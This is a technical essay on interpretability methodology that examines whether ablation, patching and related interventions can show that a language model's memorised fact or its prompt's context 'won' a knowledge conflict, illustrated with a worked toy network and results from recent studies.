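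Jeripity Venkata describes the distinction between memory heads and context heads as "dominant-function, not exclusive-function". This is a reasonable reading of Jin and colleagues' earlier work, but it is not a new measurement, since nobody can inspect attention heads through these interfaces.

### Self-repair in override experiments

As of October 2026, no published study appears to measure self-repair during a conflict between memory and context. The closest is the true/false experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, where half of the statements contradict what the model learned. But in that experiment the model judges a single statement rather than choosing between two rival facts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested name and repetition tasks, which have no memorised answer.

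Researchers have removed components jointly during conflicts, but their measurements are poorly suited to calculating self-repair. Jin and colleagues counted answers after removing dozens of heads, and *Competition of Mechanisms* did the same after ablating two. *Taming knowledge conflicts in language models* recorded probabilities. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) comes closer to a suitable measure, because it plots how ablating MLP layers changes the margin between the two answers. It also tracks how often the model gives neither answer, which helps separate a change of preference from general damage. Calculating self-repair from this margin would also require knowing the direct contribution that the ablation removed.

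After a false paragraph, Gemma answered correctly 52.7% of the time with the single-run method and 73.4% with the two-run method. The two-run method saves the heads' outputs beforehand, so changes to earlier heads can't alter the vectors it adds for later ones. The improvement is therefore indirect evidence that such changes had been weakening the single-run intervention. But it doesn't show whether the later heads were restoring a lost signal, cancelling less of it or switching to a different function.

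## Does redundancy defeat the claim that one process won?

When a model answers "Warsaw" although its prompt gives London as the capital of Poland, a researcher might make three different claims about the cause:

- **A head caused the answer.** On this prompt, the model said "Warsaw" because of what a particular head did.
- **A distinct process exists.** The model has a set of components that recalls facts and can work or fail separately from the components that copy from the prompt.
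- **That process won.** Another process was promoting "London" on the same prompt, and the memory process outweighed it.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. For example, reversing head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b changed the answers, but perhaps mainly because it made the model start copying a sentence. The third claim doesn't follow from the second, because a model with two distinct processes might use only one of them on a given prompt.

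The dispute is about what happened inside the model, so redundancy doesn't affect the weaker claim that the answer came from the model's weights. If "Warsaw" appears nowhere in the prompt, the model must have got it from its weights, whichever components were involved.

### When removing a head changes nothing

Most ablation studies assume a counterfactual theory of causation, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. In the theory's simplest form, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this definition, a head is not a cause of "Warsaw" if the model still outputs "Warsaw" when the head is removed.

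This test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. In a standard example that Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. In what philosophers call overdetermination, both rocks hit at once. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the test implies that neither throw was a cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. The bottle would still have broken without her throw, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

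Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, because the first head's activity keeps the backup from contributing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies the Hydra effect as overdetermination. Under preemption, a head may have produced the answer alone even if removing it changes nothing, whereas under overdetermination only the two heads together made the difference.

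The backups in GPT-2 small fit neither category exactly. They already contribute to the right answer in the intact model, and most of those tested contribute gradually more as the name movers weaken.

McGrath and colleagues suggest using the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation to decide whether the original layer or the compensating parts are responsible for an output. Roughly, one version of Halpern's definition lets us test a candidate cause by imagining it absent while holding some other facts as they actually were. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it first, Billy's rock never hits the bottle. When we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Similarly, in a model we can ablate a head while holding its backups at their normal outputs. Measuring the head's direct effect means holding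 every other component at its normal output, not just the backups.

However, this test can also pick out heads that made no overall difference. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to Warsaw's lead over London, a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, and the rest of the model adds 1, so Warsaw leads by 1. If we hold the neuron at −2 and remove the head, London leads by 1, so the test counts the head as a cause of "Warsaw". But if the neuron can respond, Warsaw leads by 1 with or without the head. Researchers therefore need to know whether a later component was cancelling the head's output in the intact model.

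One objection is that these puzzles concern events that either happen or don't, whereas effects in a network vary in size. If two heads both support "Warsaw", removing either one should reduce that answer's lead, even if the model still gives it. Mueller accepts that causes in networks usually add up in this way. In 2024, he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

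But measuring effect sizes doesn't entirely remove the problem. If two neurons each push a later neuron close to its maximum, removing one hardly changes the later neuron's activation. Researchers also often keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold, which turns sizes back into yes-or-no judgements. Mueller adds that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the causes that ablation misses may not be a random sample. If memorised facts are among the more redundant kinds, ablation will tend to understate the role of memory.

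If ablating a head doesn't change the output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the head was irrelevant. It doesn't show that the head mattered either, since ablating a head that does nothing would also leave the output unchanged.

### From one head to a process

Redundancy is a stronger objection to the claim that a single head is the memory process. Pythia-1.4b has at least two heads that can control answers about capitals, and GPT-2 small has at least two that help recall them. But redundancy doesn't count against the claim that the process is spread over many heads. If one head can take over another's work, that is a reason to assign both to the same process.

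The danger is that a process defined this loosely can never lose when the model gives the memorised answer. Because a logit is a sum, we can divide the components into those that raise Warsaw's lead over London, by a total of $M$, and those that lower it, by a total of $C$. Warsaw beats London exactly when

$$M > C.$$

If "the memory process" means whichever components pushed towards the memorised answer on a given prompt, then memory wins whenever the model ranks that answer above the alternative. This would be true even of a model with no separate mechanism for recall. To avoid this, researchers have to identify the components by something other than the answer they favoured on that prompt, and show that they carry information about the fact.

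In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a group of neurons that passes several common tests but doesn't meet the second condition. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, mainly by how much zeroing them reduced the correct city's lead over the other. Zeroing all 12 reduced the lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions, and the lead fell by 24% on ten new questions.

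Zeroing these neurons removed a signal that the model needed, but apparently no information about a particular country. Their activations were nearly constant across the capital questions, and when Yavuz replaced them with activations from other capital questions, the lead changed by about 1% at most. A researcher who only zeroed the neurons could easily conclude that they recall capitals.

This is one task in one small model, but it shows why a large effect under zero ablation is not enough to identify a memory process, even if the effect holds on new prompts. Jin and colleagues have better evidence for their memory heads, because replacing the country's name tests whether a head's output depends on the country.

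In a second experiment, Yavuz tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same to random neurons never had this effect.

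In 17 of those 28 cases, changing either of two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons could reverse the preference. If changing either subset is enough to lose "Scar", then "Scar" depended on both, which is closer to the opposite of overdetermination despite the resemblance. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases with an original lead below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory, partly because the cut-off was chosen after some of the results had been seen.

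The pattern makes sense if many parts contribute to the lead. Many different groups can reverse a small lead, but perhaps none can reverse a large one, so whether a group can change the answer depends partly on everything outside the group.

The groups also had much weaker effects on questions Yavuz had not used to select them. If recall generally works this way, "the memory process" would refer to many fact-specific mechanisms rather than one.

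### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

More than one group of components in a network may fully reproduce the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly, and they could interpret each circuit as, on average, about 536 different arrangements of logic gates.

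They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose states matched each algorithm's steps, even under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

Two accounts of an override might predict the same answers and the same results for a limited set of ablations. In the first, a memory process and a context process each promote an answer, and the stronger process wins. In the second, no process beats another, because a single process checks the prompt for a usable answer and retrieves the memorised one only if it finds none.

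Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ from their toy networks. The number of explanations grew with network size but fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once. Language models are much larger and learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would dominate.

Another reply is that different circuits can be versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, and the circuits were extracted using sets of words that differed in frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, three extractions for words of the same frequency shared only 21% to 27% of their connections, yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test data. Connections found only for words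 of one frequency gave 81% to 97% of their original benefit on words of other frequencies.

This helps defend the claim that there is a single copying mechanism, because finding several circuits doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms. But it equally weakens an argument for two processes that relies only on finding one circuit for memorised answers and a different one for copied answers. That argument also needs to show that each circuit fails on the other's task. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

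A more philosophical reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model, which is good if it correctly predicts the results of a stated set of interventions. By contrast, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for falsifiable causal explanations in terms of real entities.

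The pragmatic view is enough for steering a model, but it is less helpful for supporting the claim that memory won, which is about what happened in the undisturbed model. Choosing the simplest explanation may not establish what happened either. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation even in their small networks. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. For an override, those parts would include backups and suppressors.

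### One shared computation

The iterative inference hypothesis gives a different reason to doubt that one process won. If many layers each improve a running prediction, we should expect redundancy, and there may be no boundary between memory components and context components. The same layer could promote "Warsaw" on one prompt and "London" on the next, depending on what earlier layers had written. This would be consistent with the heads in Gemma that switched between promoting the memory answer and the context answer. "Warsaw" could then have the higher final score even though no separate process had won.

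Defenders of distinct processes can reply that some tasks depend on specialised parts, such as the induction heads for which Rushing and Nanda noticed no repair. Bayat Makou and colleagues provide firmer evidence that copying relies on these heads. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits for every word frequency shared a core that included all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern. In each of the five models, removing the connections of a circuit the team used for calibration reduced accuracy to zero, so the rest of the model had no complete backup for copying.

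Copying still involves some redundancy. The core shared by all the circuits retained only 14% of performance in Pythia-1.4b, but adding connections shared by most circuits restored nearly all of it. Copying seems to depend on a stable set of heads with some replaceable connections between them.

These prompts contained random words and no competing facts, so the result may not hold for overrides. If it does hold, a model could have a distinct copying process, while recall is spread over layers that do many other things. It would then be reasonable to say that copying determined the answer "London", but less clear that copying had beaten a second process.

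### Counterweights and rivals

A component that lowers the leading answer's logit may be a counterweight that responds to how strong that answer is. To be part of a competing process, it should carry information in favour of another answer. McGrath and colleagues note that the late MLP layers that reduce the top token's logit may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt, because they respond to the model's own intermediate results.

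Counterweights can also shrink the leading answer's margin, so a narrow lead is poor evidence of a strong rival. Suppose memory components add 5 logits to Warsaw, a counterweight subtracts 3 from it, and copying adds 1 to London. Warsaw then leads by only 1 logit, even though the support for London is weak.

To distinguish the two, we can ask whether a component depends on the source of the other answer. Take a head that favours Warsaw over London when the prompt says that London is the capital of Poland. It could be a memory head, or it could be a copy suppressor, which is one kind of counterweight. The two should respond differently to changes in the prompt:

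| Change to the prompt | Memory head | Copy suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raises Warsaw | Lowers London |
| False capital becomes Madrid | Still raises Warsaw | Lowers Madrid |
| Country becomes France | Raises Paris | Still lowers London |
| No false statement | Still raises Warsaw | Has no false capital to suppress |

The same reasoning applies to a head that lowers "Warsaw" and may be a context head. If the false capital changes from London to Madrid, a context head should begin to promote "Madrid". A counterweight to the memorised answer should still lower "Warsaw" by a similar amount, if the signal for "Warsaw" hasn't changed. Some heads may do both, so neither label would fully describe them.

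### Selective effects in both directions

The best evidence that recall and copying are distinct processes would be that removing one group of components impairs recall but leaves copying intact, and removing another does the reverse. Both effects should hold on prompts that the researchers didn't use to choose the groups.

Self-repair alone could not easily produce this pattern. Suppose recall and copying use the same heads, but later layers can compensate only for lost recall. Removing those heads would then seem to impair only copying. This would not explain why removing a second group of heads impairs recall and spares copying. Redundancy could hide two real effects, but it is a much less plausible explanation for finding both.

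Bayat Makou and colleagues deliberately produced such a case. They trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing all the attention heads in three of the layers impaired copying but preserved the memorised answers, while removing the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. This held on prompts set aside for testing.

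Among the circuits extracted from those six models, those for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's data, whereas the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This evidence, which the comparison of rare and common words lacked, shows that a transformer can contain two distinct processes and that current methods can detect them.

The team analysed only the models that had passed the ablation test, so we can't tell from these six how often training produces such a separation. The task also made separation easier than it would be in a language model. The memorised answer depended only on the last word of the prompt, so an MLP could look it up at that word's position. A language model recalling the capital of Poland usually needs attention heads to move information from the country's name to a later position, so recall and copying may share heads.

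The evidence from real language models points the same way but is less clear. Jin and colleagues' pruning could make a model favour either answer, but in Gemma it also damaged recall when there was no conflict. The heads chosen for JuICE had more stable effects, but that doesn't show that they belong to separate processes.

Even a clean separation would not show that one process won. In the small transformers, the first token indicated which rule to use, so the other route may have been inactive. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, the logits of both answers rise, which suggests that a language model may support both on the same prompt. To show that one process won, researchers would also have to trace that support to two distinct processes and show that the answer depends on their relative strength.

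## How to test a claimed winner by ablation

A single ablation can't show that one process won, but a sequence of interventions can come much closer. We can use an invented network, small enough that we know exactly how it works, to see what each intervention adds and how the results can mislead us.

### An invented network

A prompt gives London as the capital of Poland and then asks for the capital. Four parts of the network affect the answer:

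- A copying head adds 0.8 to London's score.
- A memory head, M1, adds 2.0 to Warsaw's score.
- A backup head, M2, adds 0.2 to Warsaw's score while M1 is working, and 1.0 once M1 is silent or reversed.
- K, a neuron in a late MLP layer, subtracts half of whatever M1 adds.

Warsaw scores 2.0 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 1.2, so it beats London's 0.8. We know that memory won because we built the network that way, but a researcher would have to find this out from interventions like these:

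| Intervention | M1 | M2 | K | Warsaw's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | Warsaw |
| Remove M1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Warsaw |
| Remove M2 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | Warsaw |
| Remove M1 and M2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | London |
| Remove M1, freeze M2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | London |
| Remove M1, freeze M2 and K | 0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | London |
| Reverse M1 (α = −0.7) | −1.4 | 1.0 | +0.7 | 0.3 | London |

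### Report direct and total effects together

M1's direct effect on Warsaw's score is 2.0, ten times that of M2, but removing either head lowers the score by only 0.2. A researcher who measured only total effects would therefore rank the two heads as equal, and one who recorded only the answer would conclude that neither matters.

Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8 after the removal of M1. M2 supplies 0.8 of this by contributing more, and K supplies 1.0 because it no longer has anything to cancel.

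Reporting both effects for every candidate head is a first check that takes little compute. One ordinary run gives all the direct effects, and each total effect takes one more run. In this case, the two numbers show that M1 strongly promotes Warsaw but that the answer doesn't depend on M1 alone. They don't show whether the 1.8 comes from a backup or from reduced cancellation. The two effects also show little about a head that works mainly through later heads.

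Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, worry little about backups because, like McGrath and colleagues, they expect enough of a large effect to survive compensation. In the invented network, only 10% of M1's direct effect survives. This is severe but realistic, because about 89% of the name movers' direct effect was restored in one test on GPT-2 small.

### Remove the candidates together

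Removing both heads lowers Warsaw's score by 1.2, although the losses from removing each head separately add up to only 0.4. The extra 0.8 shows that each head can compensate for the loss of the other. London wins when both are removed, so Warsaw needs at least one of the two heads to win on this prompt.

We can't conclude that the heads recall the capital, because removing them might give the same result if they only signalled to later layers that the answer should be a city. Removing both heads also doesn't show which one supplied the answer in the undisturbed network.

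The main difficulty is the number of combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and almost half a million triples. Co-ablation, which removes one chosen group and then tests every other head, avoids most of this work but requires a good first guess about which group to remove.

Joint removal can also break unrelated functions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* checked for this by removing the name movers along with different groups of eight heads and measuring how much the model's predictions on unrelated text changed. The KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was 0.09 with the documented backups, 0.24 with random heads and 0.47 with the heads that a gradient-based method had ranked highest. A study of overrides could run the same check on ordinary text and on questions without a false statement.

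Removing more heads doesn't always make the test stricter. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated the 26 heads of the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which lowered the right name's margin over the wrong one by 4.75 logits. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads support the right name while the circuit is intact, and removing them lowers the margin by 1.44 logits. Once the circuit is gone, they favour the wrong name, so removing them raises the margin by 1.08.

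### Freeze the parts that respond

If we remove M1 and freeze M2 at its undisturbed output of 0.2, Warsaw's score falls to 0.2 and London wins. So M2's response kept Warsaw ahead when we removed M1 alone.

The fall of 1.0 is probably the best estimate of what M1 contributed to the undisturbed network. M2's extra 0.8 was a response to the ablation, so we should freeze M2 to exclude it. K was already cancelling 1.0 of M1's direct effect of 2.0 before the ablation, so we should let K respond and count only the remaining 1.0.

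If we freeze K at −1.0 as well, Warsaw's score falls to −0.8. The fall is now 2.0, which equals M1's direct effect. This is a useful check on the accounting, though it adds no new information about M1. If freezing every later component doesn't reproduce the direct effect, something else must be responding. Rushing and Nanda found such a gap when they froze all the later components but let the final normalisation change.

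A researcher can use the sign of each component's direct effect in the undisturbed run to choose what to freeze, as in the earlier toy network. A component that both backs up and cancels would be harder to classify.

Freezing also creates states that the model would not normally reach. With K frozen, the network subtracts 1.0 from Warsaw's score to cancel a signal that is no longer there. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural internal states with those produced by three common interventions. The altered states differed from natural ones more than natural states differ from one another, even for methods that produce the expected behaviour. Freezing has the same weakness because it combines outputs from different runs, although it was not one of the three interventions.

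### Follow the separate paths

Path patching changes what one chosen part of the model receives from a component and leaves everything else as it was. We can use it to split the removal of M1 into three parts:

| Where M1 appears to be missing | Change in Warsaw's score |
|---|---|
| The output only | −2.0 |
| K only | +1.0 |
| M2 only | +0.8 |
| Everywhere | −0.2 |

The three changes add up to the total effect only because the invented network is so simple. In a real model, the separate effects can interact.

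Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for a problem that K illustrates well. One component may affect the output only through a second component, or it may affect the output directly while the second boosts or cancels its signal. Ordinary ablation can give the same result in both cases, but path patching shows whether there is a direct connection.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) formally defines the method and describes it as efficient enough for real models. That is true when testing a few chosen paths, but the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so nobody can test them all.

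Researchers also need to say exactly what they froze. When Wang and colleagues measured direct effects in the name task, they froze the other attention heads but let the MLP layers and the normalisation recompute. K is an MLP neuron, so their procedure would give M1 a direct effect of 1.0 instead of 2.0. Both figures are correct, but they shouldn't be compared across studies because they come from different procedures.

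The invented network has no normalisation, but in a real model a researcher can repeat each ablation with the normalisation factors fixed at their original values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this and found that the documented backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effect. For the other heads, average growth fell below zero, so normalisation had made some unrelated heads look like backups. Fixing the factors is also unnatural, because they no longer match the size of the residual stream, so it makes sense to report results both with and without fixed factors.

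### Restore parts as well as corrupting them

Many experiments use two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour under study and a corrupted one that doesn't. Activation patching copies a component's output from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other. Researchers call it noising when they copy corrupted outputs into the clean run, and denoising when they do the reverse.

Noising tests whether a component is necessary, so it can miss either-or pathways. If either head A or head B alone is enough to produce an answer, corrupting only one changes nothing. Denoising starts with both corrupted, and restoring either one brings the answer back, so denoising finds both.

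The opposite happens when an answer needs both heads. Noising finds them because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising misses them because restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Recall could easily work this way if M1 needs one earlier head to supply the country and another to indicate that the question is about capitals.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. Both methods can find an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both and compare the connections they find:

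| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Type of gate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

They tested this on GPT-2 small with the name task and two others. When the circuits had the same number of connections, removing one found with both methods did more damage than removing one found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined search missed fewer alternatives. In the name task, almost all the connections they classified as OR came from heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups.

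Either-or pathways can also explain why two searches find different circuits in the same network, even when they use the same method. Suppose a search removes heads one at a time and discards any head whose removal leaves the answer unchanged. In the invented network, a search that starts with memory head M1 discards it and then has to keep M2, because removing both would change the answer. A search that starts with M2 discards it and keeps M1.

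The classification depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps far more, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than existing ones, so the benefit is completeness.

In a denoising test of the invented network, the corrupted prompt replaces Poland with a made-up country. The network has no capital to recall, so M1, M2 and K contribute nothing and Warsaw scores 0. Restoring M1's clean output adds 2.0 and K then subtracts 1.0, so Warsaw wins with 1.0. This reveals the effect of M1, which looked unimportant under noising.

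Restoring M2's clean output doesn't identify M2, because it gives Warsaw just 0.2. The output was that low because M1 was active in the clean run. The either-or account applies only if both alternatives are fully active in the clean run, and a dormant backup isn't. To find M2, we would have to restore the information about Poland to M2 alone while M1 stays corrupted. M2 would then contribute 1.0, enough for Warsaw to win.

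Even if restoring M1's clean output recovers the answer, that doesn't show where the model retrieved the fact, because this output already reflects everything that earlier layers did with the clean prompt. Patching can also only find components that respond to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. A study of an override therefore needs one corrupted prompt that replaces Poland, to test recall, and another that replaces London, to test copying.

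### Look for interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that noising and denoising differ by an interaction effect, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Let $Y$ be Warsaw's score. For a component $M$,

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{removed}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}},$$

where $Y_{\text{restored}}$ comes from the corrupted run with $M$ restored, and $Y_{\text{removed}}$ from the clean run with $M$ corrupted. The noising effect is the denoising effect plus INT. For M1, INT is 1.2 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 0 = −0.8:

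| Head | Denoising effect | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (invented network) | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| M2 (invented network) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9.9 (GPT-2 small) | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |

Head 9.9, one of the three name movers, has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads. It ranks only twelfth by noising effect, because its interaction with the rest of the model cancels most of the denoising effect.

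M2's interaction with the model as a whole is zero, although M2 is the head that compensates. Measuring a head's interaction with the whole model can miss its interaction with one particular head. To find that, we subtract the effects of removing each head separately from the effect of removing both, as before, which gives 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found similar cases among the documented backups in GPT-2 small. Four of these behave like name movers. Removing the name movers changed the noising effect of three of them (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) by at most 0.02 logits, although all four have a negative INT, which could suggest redundancy with the name movers. The removal could hardly affect head 9.0, because it is in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third. Head 10.2 had an INT of only −0.07, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31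 when the name movers were removed. Head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

Denoising alone can miss heads that matter. Nine heads in the name circuit help detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 heads, but denoising ranked only one of them that high, because the other eight have little effect unless later parts of the circuit are also working. A large gap between a head's two scores suggests that its effect depends on other components, which the researcher then has to identify.

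The size of the gap also depends on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the noising and denoising rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. INT is zero if the component doesn't change between the two prompts, or if its effect adds to that of everything else. A small INT on two very similar prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backups.

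### Change the signal in steps

Reversing M1 at α = −0.7, the factor that Yu and colleagues used in Pythia-1.4b, makes London win. M1 now subtracts 1.4 from Warsaw's score, M2 adds 1.0, and K, which always opposes M1, adds 0.7. The reversal shows that M1 can control the answer, but removing M1 already showed that the network doesn't need it.

Partially ablating M1 shows how M2 responds. Suppose M1 runs at half strength, so it adds 1.0 and K subtracts 0.5. If M2's contribution rises steadily as M1 weakens, it adds 0.6 and Warsaw wins with 1.1. If M2 responds only when M1 falls below a quarter of its normal strength, it still adds 0.2. Warsaw then scores 0.7 and London wins, even though Warsaw would win if M1 were removed entirely.

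Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale makes such steps comparable between prompts. It requires several runs per prompt and a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and their straight-line law holds only within the natural range of activations. A cruder method is to remove a group's heads one after another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this with the name movers and found that the backup heads' response grew with each removal, while the response of random heads stayed flat.

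### Repeat the test with another substitute

Every result so far also depends on what replaces the ablated output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the substitute value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them.

They varied three of these choices for the name circuit and measured how much of the full model's margin remained when they ablated everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in one version. Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions specified in the circuit, and resample ablation usually gave lower scores than mean ablation.

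Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests everything a head contributes, including any signal that the answer should be a city. Replacing the head's output with its output on a question about France tests only what it contributes about the country. The 12 neurons that Yavuz studied had a large effect under zero ablation and almost none under this second kind of test.

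Later results are mixed:

- In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function were built with outputs from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, their accuracy was 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.
- Bayat Makou and colleagues found that copying circuits worked slightly better on words of the frequency used to extract them. The advantage was statistically significant in all five Pythia models under resample ablation, but in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation.
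- *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a more stable result for factual recall in GPT-2 small. The first MLP layer ranked highest whether the researchers used zero ablation, mean ablation or a swap with another prompt, although the sizes of the effects differed.

It may therefore be easier to reliably identify the most important component than to measure the size of its effect. This does little to support a claim about which process won, because that claim depends on comparing effect sizes.

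If well-matched prompt pairs are available, swapping a component's outputs between them is probably the best default. Where they aren't, Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least harm to performance, comes closest to that method. On the name task, its ranking of components correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.828 for resample, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero ablation. Its drawback is that researchers have to find a separate constant for each component by gradient descent.

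Optimal ablation doesn't prevent self-repair, because later components can still respond. The search for a replacement constant may even select one that makes backups respond more strongly. Researchers would also need to freeze those backups.

### Use new prompts and test the rival

Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit's score varied greatly between prompts even when the method stayed the same. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many single prompts. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

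Suppose that on another prompt, copying adds 1.1 to the false capital's score instead of 0.8, while the memory components behave as before. The memorised capital still scores higher, at 1.2. But removing M1 lowers that score to 1.0, so the model now answers with the false capital, even though M1 contributed the same amount on both prompts. Researchers should therefore report the scores of both answers. They should also test on prompts that weren't used to choose the heads, which requires a larger set of facts that the model demonstrably gets right.

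These interventions on M1, M2 and K test only one side of the conflict. To test the other side, we can remove the copying head. London's score falls from 0.8 to 0 and Warsaw's stays at 1.2, so the copying head supported London and did not affect recall. We can also strengthen the copying head. If the answer depends on the balance between two separate processes, London should overtake Warsaw once the head exceeds 1.5 times its normal strength, since 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

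If a single process checks the prompt before recalling anything, strengthening the signal for London could also lower Warsaw's score. Measuring both scores at each step would show such a drop, but damage to recall could also cause it. Large increases in the signal may push the copying head outside its natural range. Repeating the false statement or using a more common city would strengthen the signal more naturally, but either change could also affect which heads take part.
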